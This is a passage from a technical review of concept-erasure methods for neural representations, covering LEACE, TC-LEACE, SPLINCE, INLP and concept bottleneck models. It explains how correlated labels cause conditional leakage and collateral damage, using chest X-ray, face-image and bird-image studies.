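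Simai and colleagues simulated how much useful information is lost as correlation grows. Their artificial inputs combined three independent numbers with a four-valued concept, and they varied how strongly the concept depended on the first number. After their encoder-decoder erased the concept, a neural network's accuracy at predicting it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing at every strength of dependence. The other two numbers remained almost fully recoverable. Information about the first number declined gradually as the dependence grew, and most of it remained when the dependence was moderate. The network received only the erased representation, so the simulation did not measure conditional leakage.

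### Which cases become harder to recognise

Erasing the tube from the whole population makes diagnosis harder for some patients than for others. In the example, the unedited first number is 1 higher for any patient with a collapsed lung than for any patient without one. After LEACE, the gap between a patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube (0.7) and a patient with neither (0.3) shrinks to 0.4. The gap between a patient with only a collapsed lung (1.3) and a patient with only a tube (−0.3) grows to 1.6.

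When the label and concept are positively associated, pairs in which only the positive case has the concept are much more common than pairs in which only the negative case has it. If we pick one patient with a collapsed lung and one without, there is a 64% chance that only the first has a tube and a 4% chance that only the second does. In the remaining 32% of pairs, both or neither have a tube.

Real scores are noisy, so a smaller gap leads to more mistakes. He and colleagues derive a formula for how erasure affects a linear classifier, assuming that its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups. If the classifier separates the diagnoses by Δ standard deviations both with and without a tube, erasure changes the AUROC for the common mixed pairs from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the rare mixed pairs, the AUROC changes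 from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2).

With β = 0.6 and a classifier that starts with an AUROC of 0.90, the AUROC falls to 0.70 on the common mixed pairs and rises to 0.98 on the rare ones. If nothing else changes, the overall AUROC falls to 0.77. A hospital can make this estimate before it edits the model.

### Erasing within each label group

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the tube concept only within diagnosis groups, by making the average representation in each group the same for patients with and without a tube. Like LEACE, it does this with the smallest change possible for an edit of its form.

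In the example, TC-LEACE leaves the first number as d and replaces the second with 0.2 + 0.6d. This is 0.2 for patients without a collapsed lung and 0.8 for patients with one, which are the proportions of patients with a tube in the two groups. A recipient can therefore still use the diagnosis to guess whether a patient has a tube, but learns nothing more about the tube.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels, but the finished edit is a single formula that the hospital can apply to new images without knowing either label. The method removes up to two directions, compared with one for LEACE. It does not achieve linear guardedness over the whole population, because the diagnosis remains readable and is associated with the tube.

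### The chest X-ray study

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts had marked collapsed lungs and chest tubes. The main encoder was RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays that turns each image into 768 numbers. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested on a third.

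Each attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever performed better. For conditional leakage, the researchers also gave the attacker the diagnosis and measured how well it ranked patients within each diagnosis group. The table gives AUROCs.

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
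| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as it must by construction. On new patients, the attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the imputation ceiling of 0.886. Yet the conditional AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), above the 0.578 threshold that the researchers had set for detecting conditional leakage, based on attacks on shuffled tube labels.

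LEACE also lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.176. About 73% of this loss came from pairs in which one patient had a tube and the other did not. Before erasure, the classifier recognised collapsed lungs more easily in patients with a tube than in those without, because the tube served as a clue. After erasure, it recognised them less easily in patients with a tube. Its AUROC for telling a collapsed lung with a tube from an image with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

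TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss and left conditional leakage about the same. It also beat LEACE on pairs in which neither patient had a tube (0.854 against 0.808), so its advantage does not come only from preserving the tube as a clue. However, TC-LEACE would appear leakier than LEACE in an audit that ignored the diagnosis (0.857 against 0.804).

The choice of eraser matters much less if the recipient trains a neural network, because the network's AUROC for collapsed lungs stayed near 0.90 with either eraser. The choice also matters much less against nonlinear attackers, since neither eraser protects against them. The conditional AUROC of about 0.77 comes mainly from the neural network.

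Some of the leakage occurs because erasers work less well on new patients. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same images they released, logistic regression scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, which is about chance. After LEACE it still scored 0.564 and 0.530, as expected from the covariance argument. The neural network's conditional AUROC was 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE, so an eraser that fits the released data well also reduces nonlinear leakage somewhat.

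With two other encoders, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, although its conditional AUROC was higher than LEACE's by 0.023 and 0.025.

The evidence from a realistic medical release comes from this one pair of labels, as He and colleagues point out. Each test set also has only 34 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, and only about 100 images were available for fitting TC-LEACE's direction in that group. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before the main experiment, but they had already used the same images in exploratory runs, which suggested one of the hypotheses.

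### The face study

He and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 labelled celebrity photographs, to see how the effects depend on the strength of the association. They analysed 85 pairs of attributes, treating one as the permitted label and the other as the concept to delete. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was highest for smiling and high cheekbones. They used four general-purpose image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and kept 80% of the people in the dataset out of all exploratory work.

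After LEACE, a linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. On new people, a linear probe averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and a small neural network averaged 0.863 to 0.903. The conditional AUROC was 0.860 to 0.900, and LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage in place.

Most of this leakage has little to do with correlation. LEACE does not target nonlinear signals, which also survive for weakly associated attributes. For the same reason, the AUROC from the representation alone was only about 0.003 higher than the conditional AUROC on average. However, the linear part of the conditional leakage grew with the association. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the permitted label reached an AUROC of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the largest |β|.

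On the faces, the loss formula predicted the part of the AUROC loss that came from mixed pairs with an average error of about 0.003, using only measurements from the unedited representations. It explained 92% to 96% of the variation between attribute pairs. On the X-rays, it overestimated that part of the loss (0.146 predicted, 0.128 actual) because LEACE's guarantee held only partly on new patients.

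TC-LEACE failed one of its prespecified tests on the faces. The researchers had predicted it would reduce the linear classifier's loss on mixed pairs, averaged over all 85 attribute pairs. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests (p-values of 0.056 to 0.109). The benefit was concentrated in the third of pairs with the strongest association, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction and has almost no association to preserve.

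CelebA attributes such as high cheekbones are not sensitive, so the study shows how the leakage behaves but does not measure how much harm it does. Both studies also cover only binary labels and concepts. Removing the remaining leakage would require a nonlinear eraser that works within label groups, which He and colleagues do not offer.

### Preserving the label's covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the goal of linear guardedness over the whole population but try to protect the permitted label. Their method is now known as SPLINCE, though an early version of the paper calls it SPLICE. It looks for a projection P that satisfies two conditions:

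P · Cov(x, concept) = 0 and P · Cov(x, label) = Cov(x, label)

SPLINCE uses the projection that changes the representation least among those that meet two conditions. The first is linear guardedness, and the second is that the representation's covariance with the label stays exactly the same.

Holstege and colleagues proved that the second condition makes no difference if someone retrains a linear classifier on the result without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same direction and differ only in how they rearrange what is left, and a newly trained classifier can undo that rearrangement. In the example with d and t, both methods keep only the combination d − 0.6t. LEACE stores it in the first number, while SPLINCE stores scaled copies of it in both.

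He and colleagues found the same in practice. On the X-rays, the results for linear models retrained after SPLINCE and after LEACE differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE is designed to keep the linear signal for the label, so it also has to leave conditional leakage whenever the label and the concept are associated.

SPLINCE can help when the classifier is frozen or regularised. Holstege and colleagues tested frozen Llama language models on sentences about professions, each scored for stereotype (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, one extra point of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before the edit, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, where 1 would mean no effect. The multiplier for factual gender was 15.7 before the edit, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE made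 the model more sensitive to factual gender than it was originally. In Llama 3 8B, the multiplier for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when the second condition will help, and they report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

### Separating label and concept before erasure

Another remedy changes the representation before deleting the concept, so that the deletion removes less information about the label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures the overlap between two concepts by how much a LEACE edit for one reduces a probe's ability to predict the other. It then trains a transformation that lowers the overlap while keeping the label readable, and applies an ordinary eraser to the result.

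One test used Waterbirds, a set of images in which the type of bird is the label and the background is the concept to delete. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, was 56.5% for the unedited representations and 13.7% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. Separating bird type from background before applying either method raised it to 74.5% with LEACE and 74.2% with SPLINCE. The gains were smaller on a set of tweets and a set of online comments, at about 8 percentage points for LEACE.

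The comparison included only edits that left a linear probe little information about the background across the whole population. The covariance argument still applies. If the edited representations were exactly guarded and a linear classifier could still recognise the birds, the background would remain readable within at least one type of bird wherever bird type and background are associated. How much the concepts overlap in a representation also depends on the model that produced it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that their nonlinear eraser preserved more useful information in representations from more capable models, which already separate concepts better.

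### An edit that increased conditional leakage

*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for removing age, sex and race from representations of chest X-rays. The method fits a linear regression that predicts each number in the representation from these attributes, then subtracts the prediction. Unlike LEACE, it needs the true attributes of every new image. On representations from a Google model, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, but Weber and colleagues tested only linear predictors.

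He and colleagues applied this orthogonalisation to chest tubes and found that it increased conditional leakage. With RAD-DINO, a neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 before the edit to 0.944 after it. The increase ranged from 0.066 to 0.142 across the three encoders.

The method subtracts the whole average difference between patients with and without a tube, including the part that exists only because their diagnoses differ. Suppose a representation contained only the diagnosis d, with the same rates as in the earlier example. LEACE would replace it with a constant. Orthogonalisation would turn it into d − 0.6t + 0.3. Anyone who knows the diagnosis could then work out whether the patient has a tube, although the original representation contained no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis itself. He and colleagues ran this analysis after their main experiment and only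 for chest tubes. The effect may be weaker for age, sex and race, which are usually less correlated with a diagnosis than its treatment is.

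## Why does removing one concept damage others?

Deleting a concept can damage other information for two geometric reasons. First, the direction an eraser deletes may partly represent a correlated concept. Second, the model may store two concepts along overlapping directions, so deleting even the correct direction for one removes some of the other.

### Why a probe uses features it does not need

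INLP deletes the direction that a trained probe uses, on the assumption that this direction belongs to the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this assumption can fail even in conditions that favour the probe. In their setting, some numbers in the representation depend only on the concept and the rest depend only on the main task. The probe may give weight to the task's numbers even though the concept's numbers are enough to classify every example correctly.

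The reason is the margin, the distance from a classifier's decision boundary to the nearest example. A maximum-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough on perfectly separable data. Suppose a probe uses only the concept's numbers, and we rotate its weights by a small angle θ towards the task's numbers. The concept's contribution shrinks by a fraction of only about θ²/2, while the task's contribution grows in proportion to θ. If the task correlates with the concept in the examples nearest the boundary, those examples move away from it. Other examples may move closer, but they started farther away. The margin therefore grows, even if the correlation holds only for those few nearest examples.

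### One step of INLP in two dimensions

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a picture of profession and gender, which can be described with coordinates. The first number is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and the second is 1 or 3 for women and −1 or −3 for men. Female surgeons always have a gender value of 3 and male nurses always have −3, so the examples with the weakest gender signal are female nurses at (1, 1) and male surgeons at (−1, −1).

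A probe for gender that uses only the second number has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers has a margin of √2 (about 1.41), the largest possible here. INLP therefore deletes the direction (1, 1), which turns a representation (p, g) into ((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2).

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, weak gender signal | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse, strong gender signal | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
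| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male surgeon, weak gender signal | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon, strong gender signal | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |

Suppose a frozen classifier answers "nurse" whenever the first number is positive. Before the edit, it was always right and didn't use gender. After the edit, it still classifies the male nurse correctly but misclassifies the female nurse with a strong gender signal as a surgeon. The edit also made the people at (0, 0) indistinguishable. Setting the second number to zero instead would have removed gender and left every profession intact.

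Further steps can't repair this, because a projection discards information. In the example, the one remaining direction still helps to predict gender, so INLP deletes it too and everyone's representation becomes (0, 0). Kumar and colleagues proved that each step shortens the representation as long as the new probe finds something earlier steps did not remove, so enough steps can remove everything in it. On real data the length did not fall to zero, probably because those representations also contain information unrelated to the concept.

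### Tests on classifiers that did not use the concept

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on four datasets, each with a task and a concept to remove. In the synthetic sentences, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. In sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". In two collections of tweets, the tasks were to detect mentions of other users and positive sentiment, and the concepts were the author's gender and race, respectively. The researchers varied the share of examples in which the task and concept labels matched, where 50% means no correlation.

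They started with classifiers that could not have learned the concept. For example, they trained the contradiction classifier only on sentences without negation words. Deleting the concept should not change such a classifier's accuracy.

INLP instead reduced these classifiers' accuracy on MultiNLI to 50%, the level of guessing, whenever the labels were correlated at all. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic sentences, it fell to 50% even without correlation, and did so sooner when the correlation was stronger. Retraining the final classifier after every step helped, but accuracy still dropped by more than 20% when over 80% of the labels matched.

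Much of this damage comes from the probes. When the negation and contradiction labels were uncorrelated, a probe could not detect negation in the contradiction classifier's representation. When they were correlated, the probe's accuracy rose with the correlation because it was predicting negation from contradiction. INLP then deleted the information about contradiction. Amnesic probing treats a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that a model uses the deleted concept, but for the same reason, accuracy can drop in a model that doesn't use it.

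Stopping INLP early, commonly when the main task's accuracy begins to fall, can make matters worse. On synthetic sentences with 80% matching labels, a classifier that had not relied on sentence length was using it by that point, and changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The shift was about 10 points when the researchers retrained the classifier after each step.

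### A score for reliance on the concept

Researchers can rarely change a concept in the input as easily as they can change sentence length. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a spuriousness score based on minority examples, which break the usual correlation. In MultiNLI, these are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictory pairs that contain negation words.

spuriousness = |1 − (classifier's minority accuracy) / (clean classifier's minority accuracy)|

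If a clean classifier is right on 80% of the minority examples and the tested one on 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score correlated strongly with the results of directly changing the sentence length (0.83 or 0.95, depending on how noisy the labels were). However, it doesn't separate reliance on the concept from general damage. A classifier that guesses at random would be right 50% of the time and score 0.375, even though it doesn't use the concept.

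Kumar and colleagues used the spuriousness score to evaluate adversarial removal, which trains the representation and the task classifier together with a concept probe and adjusts the representation to make the probe fail. They proved that adding some of the concept to a representation can widen the task classifier's margin without changing the probe's accuracy, so training may favour a representation that still contains the concept. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. It raised the score of classifiers that started clean, on both MultiNLI and the synthetic data.

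The probe's accuracy did not show whether the removal had succeeded. It fell only to about the share of examples whose concept and task labels match, which is the accuracy a probe can reach by predicting the concept from the task label. It would be the same for a representation that kept the task but had the concept perfectly removed.

### What later erasers fix

These results are from 2022 and concern erasers that rely on a trained probe. LEACE, published a year later, computes its edit from averages and covariances, so a few examples near a boundary can't determine the direction. For a concept with two values, it also removes at most one direction, which rules out the gradual collapse seen with INLP.

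LEACE still changes concepts that are correlated with the one it removes. If nursing is more common among women than among men, removing gender also changes the profession number, just as the diagnosis number changed in the chest tube example. TC-LEACE and the single-occupation probes proposed in *Null It Out* avoid this by working within label groups.

Correlated data can also contaminate directions found without a maximum-margin probe. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted a direction for each of the 40 attributes in CelebA by regressing the representation on the attribute's label. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", got similar directions. When the researchers added the "necktie" direction to the representation of a face in an image generator, the new image sometimes had a moustache and glasses too.

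Erogullari and colleagues then measured the damage from a deletion. They stamped a date on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box far more often to photographs with a stamp. A network trained to recognise blond hair learned to rely on the stamp. Deleting the stamp's fitted direction raised accuracy only slightly on stamped photographs and lowered it considerably on unstamped ones. They then adjusted all the concept directions together, with a penalty on any overlap between them. Deleting the stamp's adjusted direction gave good accuracy on both stamped and unstamped photographs.

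The penalty made some attributes harder to detect along their new directions. The drop was largest for "young", while "pale skin" became easier to detect. The method also assumes that the representation has many more dimensions than there are concepts to separate.

### When two concepts share directions

Under the superposition hypothesis, directions overlap in the model itself, so estimating them better would not remove the overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this from a similar-looking case, in which a model stores two concepts along perpendicular directions that are both at 45 degrees to its units. Every unit then responds to both concepts, but the directions don't overlap, so an engineer can delete one concept without affecting the other.

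*Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that when the directions for two concepts overlap, changing one concept disturbs the other. The overlap may also be useful to the model. For instance, the days of the week may share a few dimensions because their arrangement in those dimensions represents their order. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. The networks arranged correlated words so that their overlaps reinforced each other. This suggests that correlation in the data can produce overlap in the model, so the two causes of damage often occur together.

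*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies features that overlap but are uncorrelated. Its model compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then estimates all 16 from those numbers. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The researchers set the cosine ρ between the directions of two features, A and B. A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, 1 that they are the same, and −1 that they are opposite.

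Suppose that B lies along (1, 0) and A along (0.9, 0.436), so that ρ is 0.9. Deleting B's direction sets the first number to zero and leaves only (0, 0.436) of A. A linear edit can restore A by turning (0, 0.436) back into (0.9, 0.436), but this stretches a vector of length 0.436 to length 1. Anything else that lies along the second number, including noise and other concepts, grows by the same factor. Samanta and colleagues proved that an edit which removes B completely and preserves A exactly must amplify some direction by at least

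1/√(1 − ρ²)

This factor is about 1.2 for a cosine of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. At a cosine of 1 or −1, no linear edit can remove B completely and leave A unchanged. At a cosine of 0.9, an edit that removes B completely without amplifying anything changes A's contribution by at least 56% of its length.

The bound also applies to SPLINCE, whose two conditions have the same form. Holstege and colleagues assume that the useful information lies in the directions that covary with the permitted label. Suppose A is that label, B is the concept, and the features are independent. The directions that covary with the label and the concept are then the directions of A and B themselves. In this case SPLINCE can preserve A only with the amplification described above, and its two conditions contradict each other when A and B point in opposite directions.

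### Deleting the direction or silencing the output

Samanta and colleagues tested several edits on 30 models in which A and B pointed in opposite directions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting B from the model's output for B, and the mean squared error of the output for A.

| | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Deleting B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
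| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Training B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

LEACE hid B but more than doubled the error on A. Always reporting A as absent would give an error of about 0.041, so the model's output for A had become useless. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which does not cover A.

Training B's output towards zero did not harm A. The encoder (the part that compresses the input) was frozen, so this training changed only the weights and bias that produce B's output. The bias is a constant added to B's score before the model replaces negative values with zero. Training pushed nearly all of B's scores below zero, so the model output zero for them regardless of how they differed.

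Restoring the original bias, a single number, raised the detection of B from 0.504 to 0.820. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the model again recognised 37% of the inputs that contained B. This test shows that the information had survived, but it is not a practical attack because it requires a saved copy of the old bias. Replacing the negative scores with their absolute values also increased the output for B, but this did not show recovery, because the output was higher when only A was present than when only B was.

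The recovery disappeared when the encoder could change during suppression. When the encoder learned at the same rate as the rest of the model, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the four compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. B's contribution to those numbers had shrunk to about 1% of its original size.

B's contribution shrank just as much in a separate run without the loss on B's own output, where the researchers trained the model only to reconstruct the other 15 features. Since B was independent of those features, it only added noise to their reconstruction through the shared dimensions, and training reduced that noise. When the researchers removed B from the training inputs, its contribution did not shrink at all.

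Some information about B still remained. A more flexible classifier based on decision trees detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a small amount of noise to the compressed numbers lowered the AUROC to 0.502, so the remaining signal was weak and fragile.

### From four dimensions to thousands

The amplification bound is a theorem about linear edits, so it holds in a model of any size for two concepts whose directions have a given cosine. The experiment also proves that a usable signal can remain when the output shows no sign of it, but it can't establish how often either problem occurs in a large language model.

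Sixteen features in four dimensions are unusually crowded, and the researchers chose the opposite directions themselves. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the required amplification is negligible. Serious damage in a large model would therefore come mainly from concepts that training has placed close together or opposite each other. When Samanta and colleagues let small models learn their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs if they occurred independently, and in 48% if they never occurred together. The second condition also made both features slightly rarer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

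How well restoring the bias worked depended on the model's design. In models that learned their own directions, it raised detection of B only from 0.540 to 0.658. With an extra trainable layer, detection reached only 0.538. With a smoother output function that does not cut off negative scores, suppression shrank the output but barely affected detection, so there was little to recover. The researchers also changed a bias in a small language model, but they did not test whether this restored the suppressed word in the right contexts.

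*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found some evidence in full-size image generators that erasing a concept does more damage to its neighbours when it overlaps more with other concepts. Its overlap estimates for five concepts in one version of Stable Diffusion ranged from 0.27 for "castle" to 0.89 for "dog". In a larger version, the estimate for "castle" was 0.72, so overlap has to be measured separately for each model.

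## What passes through a concept bottleneck, and do edits to it work?

A concept bottleneck model gives every labelled concept its own score, instead of a direction that can overlap with others. Fixing that score at a constant cuts its direct path to the decision. But the decision can still depend on the deleted concept, because the other scores often contain information beyond their own labels.

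### Training and correcting a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model into a concept encoder g, which computes the concept scores from an input x, and a label predictor f, which makes the decision from those scores. The training data must contain the true concept labels c as well as the correct decision y, and there are three ways to use them:

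- In independent training, g learns to predict c from x, and f separately learns to predict y from the true labels c.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns to predict y from the scores g(x).
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising λ × (concept loss) + (task loss).

A small λ gives priority to the decision. At λ = 0, the scores are not trained to match the concepts, so the model is an ordinary network.

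The scores can be hard (0 or 1), soft (a probability), or logits, which are unbounded numbers that a fixed formula converts to probabilities. If the model misses a bird's black wings, a person who notices can raise that score from 0.2 to 1, and f then recomputes the species. Researchers call this an intervention. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), joint training makes the initial decisions more accurate but interventions less effective, and hard scores prevent bottleneck leakage but lower accuracy.

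Koh and colleagues argued for concept bottlenecks partly on the grounds that they are easy to edit. They also trained linear probes on ordinary networks, and the probes predicted the concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did. They added that even a good probe does not show how to change a network's representation of one concept without changing others.

### How a correct score can carry a second concept

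Suppose half of all birds have black wings and half, independently, have a curved beak. A model gives every bird without black wings a "black wings" score of 0.01. Black-winged birds get 0.99 if their beak is curved and 0.51 if it is not. Rounding the scores gives the correct wing label for every bird, so the model's accuracy on this concept is 100%. But the score also shows which black-winged birds have a curved beak. It contains 0.5 bits of information about beak shape on average (1 bit for birds with black wings and none for the others), although the true wing label contains none.

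If an engineer deletes "curved beak" by holding its score constant, the copy of that information in the "black wings" score remains. This copy also makes corrections unreliable. Raising a straight-beaked bird's "black wings" score from 0.51 to 1, to confirm that its wings are black, also changes f's input to indicate a curved beak.

The concept loss penalizes such scores, but often only weakly. For a black-winged bird, a score of 0.51 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.67, compared with 0.01 for a score of 0.99. If λ is 0.01, the difference adds less than 0.007 to the total loss, so a slightly better species prediction can outweigh it.

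Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of bottleneck leakage. Write Ĉᵢ for the score of concept i, Cᵢ for its true label and Y for the correct decision. The score contains excess information about another concept j if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

and excess information about the task if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The right-hand sides need not be zero. Black wings make a dark colour more likely, so even a perfectly accurate score for one is evidence about the other. "Dark colour" is therefore a proxy concept, and the definitions do not count this association as bottleneck leakage. Deleting "black wings" requires dealing with both the proxy and the leakage.

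As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influence an output, to show in 2021 that a concept score can be accurate without relying only on features of that concept. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a label predictor can extract information about other concepts or the task from soft scores and, to a lesser extent, from hard scores. Hard scores can leak this information because a model's mistakes can follow a pattern. If an encoder mistakes dark blue wings for black ones only on birds with curved beaks, the hard score still contains some information about beaks.

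### Measures and causes of bottleneck leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned similar comparisons into scores. Their concepts-task score for concept i is

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct decision. An interconcept score compares the information that two predicted concepts share with the information that their true labels share. Both are zero if the predictions contain nothing extra.

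Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem at all. On 3dshapes, a set of artificial images, Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models with soft scores, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both models predicted every concept and every task label correctly. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true concept labels, which should not hurt a model that uses the scores as intended. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a label predictor trained on the true concept labels, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

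Across eight dataset settings, the concepts-task score had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with this kind of shortfall. The interconcept score's correlation was usually lower, at 0.41 to 0.86. The correlation for an older measure, which trains small networks to predict one concept from another's score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

In these experiments, weak concept supervision (a small λ) increased bottleneck leakage. A larger λ reduced it but never removed it entirely, and a very large λ could make the model learn the task badly. Logits carried more excess information than probabilities because they can hold more information. Removing a large share of the concept labels increased bottleneck leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the models put the missing information into the remaining scores. When the decision was not a linear function of the concepts, using a linear label predictor also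 increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what all the scores together reveal about the decision once every true concept label is known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true labels and another on both those labels and the scores. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the excess information in the scores. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, it fell as λ increased. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Some were negative, mostly with small datasets and less reliable classifiers, although the true quantity cannot be negative.

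This measure would be zero in the beak example, because the scores depend only on the true labels for wings and beaks. It detects information from outside the concept list, but not a copy of one listed concept in another's score. The interconcept comparison is therefore more relevant to deletion.

### Why training leaves extra information in the scores

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards each part of the representation for predicting its concept but does not penalize it for containing other information. In principle, a single part could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

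Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing penalty. For each component Zⱼ, it reduces I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information Zⱼ still contains about the input once the concept label is known. In practice, the model predicts each component from its concept label, and the training loss penalizes the error. For a binary concept, this pulls the component towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent.

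Almudévar and colleagues tested this by withholding some properties from the concept list and checking whether the representation still contained information about them. The percentages for unlabelled information below are the share of uncertainty about the withheld, task-related properties that the representation removed, beyond what the true concept labels already explained. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species.

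| | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck | Stochastic bottleneck | Minimal bottleneck, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, unlabelled information | 35.0% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D, task accuracy | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, unlabelled information | 45.5% | 18.1% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D, task accuracy | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled information | 19.8% | 18.5% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
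| CIFAR-10, task accuracy | 72.1% | 73.8% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| CUB, unlabelled information | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| CUB, task accuracy | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 73.5% |

On the two sets of simple objects, most of the standard bottleneck's accuracy came from information outside the labelled concepts. Accuracy fell from near 100% to between 25% and 30% when the penalty removed that information. The standard bottleneck also kept information about properties unrelated to the task, which reduced the uncertainty about them by 7.4% on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. The minimal bottleneck removed this information completely, even with the weakest penalty.

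Information in a representation does not always reach the decision. On MPI3D, the stochastic bottleneck, which models correlations between concepts, kept 24.3% of the unlabelled information in its representation. Its accuracy was still as low as the minimal bottleneck's, because its label predictor receives only values of 0 or 1.

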